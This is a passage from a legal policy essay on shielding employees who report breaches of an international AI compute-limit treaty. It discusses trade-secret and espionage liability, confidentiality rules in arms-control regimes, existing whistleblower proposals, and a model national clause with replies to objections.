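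An employee might narrowly miss a condition, for example by attaching a file that a judge later finds irrelevant. That mistake would probably lead to a civil claim at worst if the report went to the Department of Commerce, but it could lead to a charge under section 1831 if the report went to the secretariat, because the employee knew that member governments would learn of the breach. A matching limit in section 1831 would prevent this by providing that a foreign government does not "benefit" from a disclosure merely because the treaty body told it about a breach.

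The EU would have to recognise the treaty body as a reporting channel. The Whistleblower Directive already protects people who report to EU institutions, and the EU could extend that protection to people who report to bodies created by treaties it has joined. It would also have to bring the compute limit within the directive's scope, as it did with the AI Act. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive would not have to be amended to add the treaty body, because it doesn't exclude any recipient. Ireland could act sooner by changing its own law.

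### Company secrets in arms-control law

Arms-control treaties have dealt with company secrets for decades and already contain most of the confidentiality rules that a reporting body would need. But those rules mainly govern how inspectors and governments handle secrets, and the treaties give employees no right to disclose them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work. It may release confidential information only through approved procedures and only as the convention requires, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

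The OPCW also grades information by sensitivity. Its *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) lists the main factors, including the damage that disclosure could do to a state or a commercial firm and the advantage it could give to another state or an individual. On that scale, the dates of a training run would need light protection, while the model's architecture files would need the heaviest.

Part C of the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets inspected states take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect secrets, as long as they demonstrate compliance. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that allows them to do their job.

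The rules are weaker once a secret has leaked. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The OPCW Preparatory Commission drew up rules for a separate commission to settle confidentiality disputes, but that commission handles disputes between the organisation and member states. A company whose secret has leaked therefore depends on its government to complain.

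The US law that implements the convention covers a wide range of business information. BIS's *Part 718*, which defines the covered information, includes research data, pricing data and plant designs. The law generally exempts this information from freedom-of-information requests, according to govinfo. If a company objects to a planned disclosure in the national interest, it gets a review and a hearing. The government must then tell the company at least 10 days in advance whether the disclosure will go ahead, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §6744*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the US government makes these disclosures, not an employee.

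The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has similar rules. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. *Article XIII* of the draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes that passage. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". A state can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of taking it away. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to full run logs.

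*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards protect informants from retaliation by their own governments, which leaves any such protection to domestic law.

Employees do have one recognised role, as people inspectors may question. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. An employee who answers an inspector's question can argue that the treaty authorised the disclosure, but one who contacts the inspector first cannot.

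### What AI proposals say about whistleblowers

Several proposals for AI agreements count on whistleblowers to reveal breaches, but few deal with the lawsuits and criminal charges those people could face.

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the one in the running case would be 156 times that limit. It would protect people who in good faith give credible information about a violation to the coalition of member states or to any single member. Members would have to prevent retaliation, which the draft defines to include "civil or criminal actions". Nondisclosure agreements that purported to limit protected reports would be void.

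Those words would cover a trade-secret suit and a charge of economic espionage, although the draft names neither. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concentrates on how employees could report safely. A developer would regularly send staff to a building secured by the inspecting side, so that a whistleblower's visit would look like everyone else's. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees could disclose. Employees could describe a violation and say where to investigate, but could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code unless technology kept the copies confidential. The appendix on whistleblowers contains no rule on liability. But if the developer itself had accepted the list of permitted disclosures, a report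 within that list would have the owner's consent and so would not be misappropriation.

Other proposals aim to protect and reward whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests asylum guarantees and reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance. Scher's 2026 paper adds rewards modelled on the SEC's, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

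*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and reports that between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. It recommends prohibiting employers from retaliating and giving visas to foreign whistleblowers. However, a ban on retaliation might not stop a trade-secret suit, because a company could argue that it was only enforcing its rights.

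The clearest proposal on trade secrets is domestic. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the US immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, even if nobody has broken the law, but only for disclosures to lawyers and bodies such as regulators and Congress. The bills now before Congress are mainly about retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) compares them with California's SB 53.

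| Proposal | Main protection | Liability for disclosing secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Asylum, confidential channels, ban on retaliation | Bars civil and criminal actions and voids nondisclosure agreements |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Private meetings and agreed limits on disclosure | No rule, but the agreed limits could amount to consent |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Asylum and surveillance-resistant channels | No rule apparent |
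| Scher | Rewards, anonymity, asylum | No rule apparent |
| Beri and Baker | Rewards, anonymity, ban on retaliation by employers | No specific rule apparent |
| Wilson and colleagues | Ban on retaliation, wider US immunity | Removes it for reports to domestic authorities only |

### A model clause

A clause in national law could read:

> (1) An individual is not liable, under any law or contract that protects a company's confidential information, for copying that information or disclosing it in confidence to the Reporting Office of the Treaty Secretariat, if the individual reasonably believes that it shows a breach of the compute limit and that disclosing it is necessary to show the breach.
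>
> (2) Paragraph (1) does not cover model weights, source code, architecture files or training data, but an individual may tell the Office where to find them.
>
> (3) An individual need not report to an employer or a national authority first.
>
> (4) For the purposes of the law on economic espionage, a foreign government does not benefit from a disclosure merely because the Office tells it about a breach.
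>
> (5) This section does not protect a person who acts on a foreign government's instructions or for payment from one. It does not limit any other defence.

A national parliament cannot bind an international body, so the treaty would need a companion rule:

> The Office may use a report only to verify compliance. It may give member states its findings, but not the confidential information in the report or the identity of the person who made it.

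The clause names a single recipient. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also protect a report to any member state, which would help if the treaty body were slow or unwilling to act. But it would let an employee send a developer's records directly to the government of its main rival. A named office fits Menell's theory of the trusted intermediary better, because the treaty can impose a duty of secrecy on the office before any report arrives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that, in domestic law, a clear reporting process can improve accountability while managing the risk to trade secrets.

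The one office named may fail, so paragraph (5) preserves other defences. The Dublin colleague could still rely on Article 5 after reporting to somebody else.

The clause requires a reasonable belief instead of good faith. A good-faith test lets the company question the employee's motives, and whistleblowers often have several. Of those Beri and Baker studied, at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, but between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing. Under a reasonable-belief test, the court looks at the evidence the employee had. This test is stricter than the US immunity, which requires only a suspicion, because a baseless report can do more harm when it reaches an international body. The clause should also protect employees who make a reasonable mistake about what the treaty covers, since few engineers can interpret a treaty.

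The limits on content combine a flexible necessity test with a fixed list. The necessity test resembles the one in the Whistleblower Directive, and full run logs would again be the difficult case. The fixed list lets an employee leave out the architecture files without predicting what a judge would consider necessary.

A fixed list would work less well for a treaty that also restricted research. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let members prohibit work on more efficient training methods, and the best proof of a violation might be the code itself. The employee could tell the Office where the code was, but the company might delete it before inspectors arrived. Scher's 2026 catalogue of verification mechanisms includes a duty to keep records and disclose them on request, which would reduce that risk.

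Requiring employees to try a national authority first would give the home state a chance to stop the breach quietly, but it could also delay the report to the secretariat until the breach was over. In the running case, the run lasted 90 days, and the Whistleblower Directive normally allows an authority three months before an employee may go public. An employee who reported on day 30 and waited three months would reach the secretariat a month after the run had ended. The requirement would be worse still if the government had ordered the run, because the employee would be warning the people responsible.

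Many employees may try closer channels without being told to. In Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases, half the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, while over 80% made their last report outside it. If anything, internal reporting may be more common than the sample shows, because a complaint that a company resolves internally rarely becomes famous.

### Objections and replies

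#### Cover for spies

The clause would make it hard for agents caught sending files abroad to defend themselves as whistleblowers, a claim prosecutors might worry every such agent would make. To qualify, a spy would have to send the material to the Reporting Office instead of a foreign intelligence service and leave out the files that a rival developer would most want, and Ding would have met neither condition.

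Paragraph (5) would deny protection to an employee whom a foreign government recruited to report a breach, even if the report was true and useful. Lawmakers could reasonably prefer to protect such employees, but a rule that let foreign governments pay American engineers for company records would have little chance in Congress. Scher and colleagues warned that rewards might look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Rewards from the secretariat's own budget would be easier to defend than rewards from a rival state.

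#### Leakage to rival developers

Wilson and colleagues responded to the fear of leaks by arguing that information given privately to the government is very unlikely to reach a competitor. They also found few examples of whistleblowers who had harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. This is a good answer for a domestic regulator, but a much weaker one for a treaty whose members have their own AI industries, because a government may want its national developer to catch up.

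The draft by Scher and colleagues requires its treaty body to take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A report from San Francisco would therefore reach the Chinese government in full. The draft also commits the body to revealing a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but it is hard to see how the body could keep that commitment if it must pass on everything it receives.

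The companion rule in the model clause would send governments only the finding, for example that a run exceeded the limit by about 56%. But governments would then have to trust the Office, and Scher and colleagues believe, probably rightly, that the United States and China will insist on verifying compliance for themselves. As a compromise, experts from the government raising the concern could examine the original records at the secretariat without taking copies. This would prevent them from taking away a run log, though they could still remember three figures.

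#### False or planted reports

A rival developer or an employee with a grudge could forge a scheduling extract. Rewards would increase the temptation to do so, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when investigators can independently confirm the allegation. The clause does not protect someone who knows a report is false, because that person does not reasonably believe it.

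A false report could waste inspections even if it were soon exposed. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ordinarily limit challenge inspections to 20 a year for each member, and each inspection would require credible information and the consensus of an executive council. The Office should therefore check a report against electricity records or the company's own declarations before proposing an inspection. The consensus rule protects against planted reports, but it has a serious drawback, because the council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of itself.

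#### Loss of control by the home state

A government might accept all these safeguards and still object to its citizens reporting it to an international body. Part of the reply is that the government agreed to the treaty's limit and to the means of checking it. An exception that required the home state's approval would also fail in the cases where other treaty members most needed it.

National security concerns are harder to address. The model clause removes liability only under laws and contracts that protect company information, so a government could still prosecute someone who disclosed classified records. A government could also classify the records of an illegal run to silence the people who worked on it. The treaty could limit this by prohibiting members from classifying the bare fact that a run exceeded the limit. Members would probably accept this rule more readily than a right to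 send military files to the secretariat.

The exchange between members might also be unequal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state groups that evade compute rules, but gives them a low rating against states. An authoritarian government could keep a secret project within a small, closely watched team, while American engineers reported their employers under the protection of independent courts. Congress could respond by delaying its amendment until other members with leading developers had enacted the same clause. That would make the legal obligations equal, but an employee in a country without independent courts would still rely mainly on anonymity and the promise of asylum.
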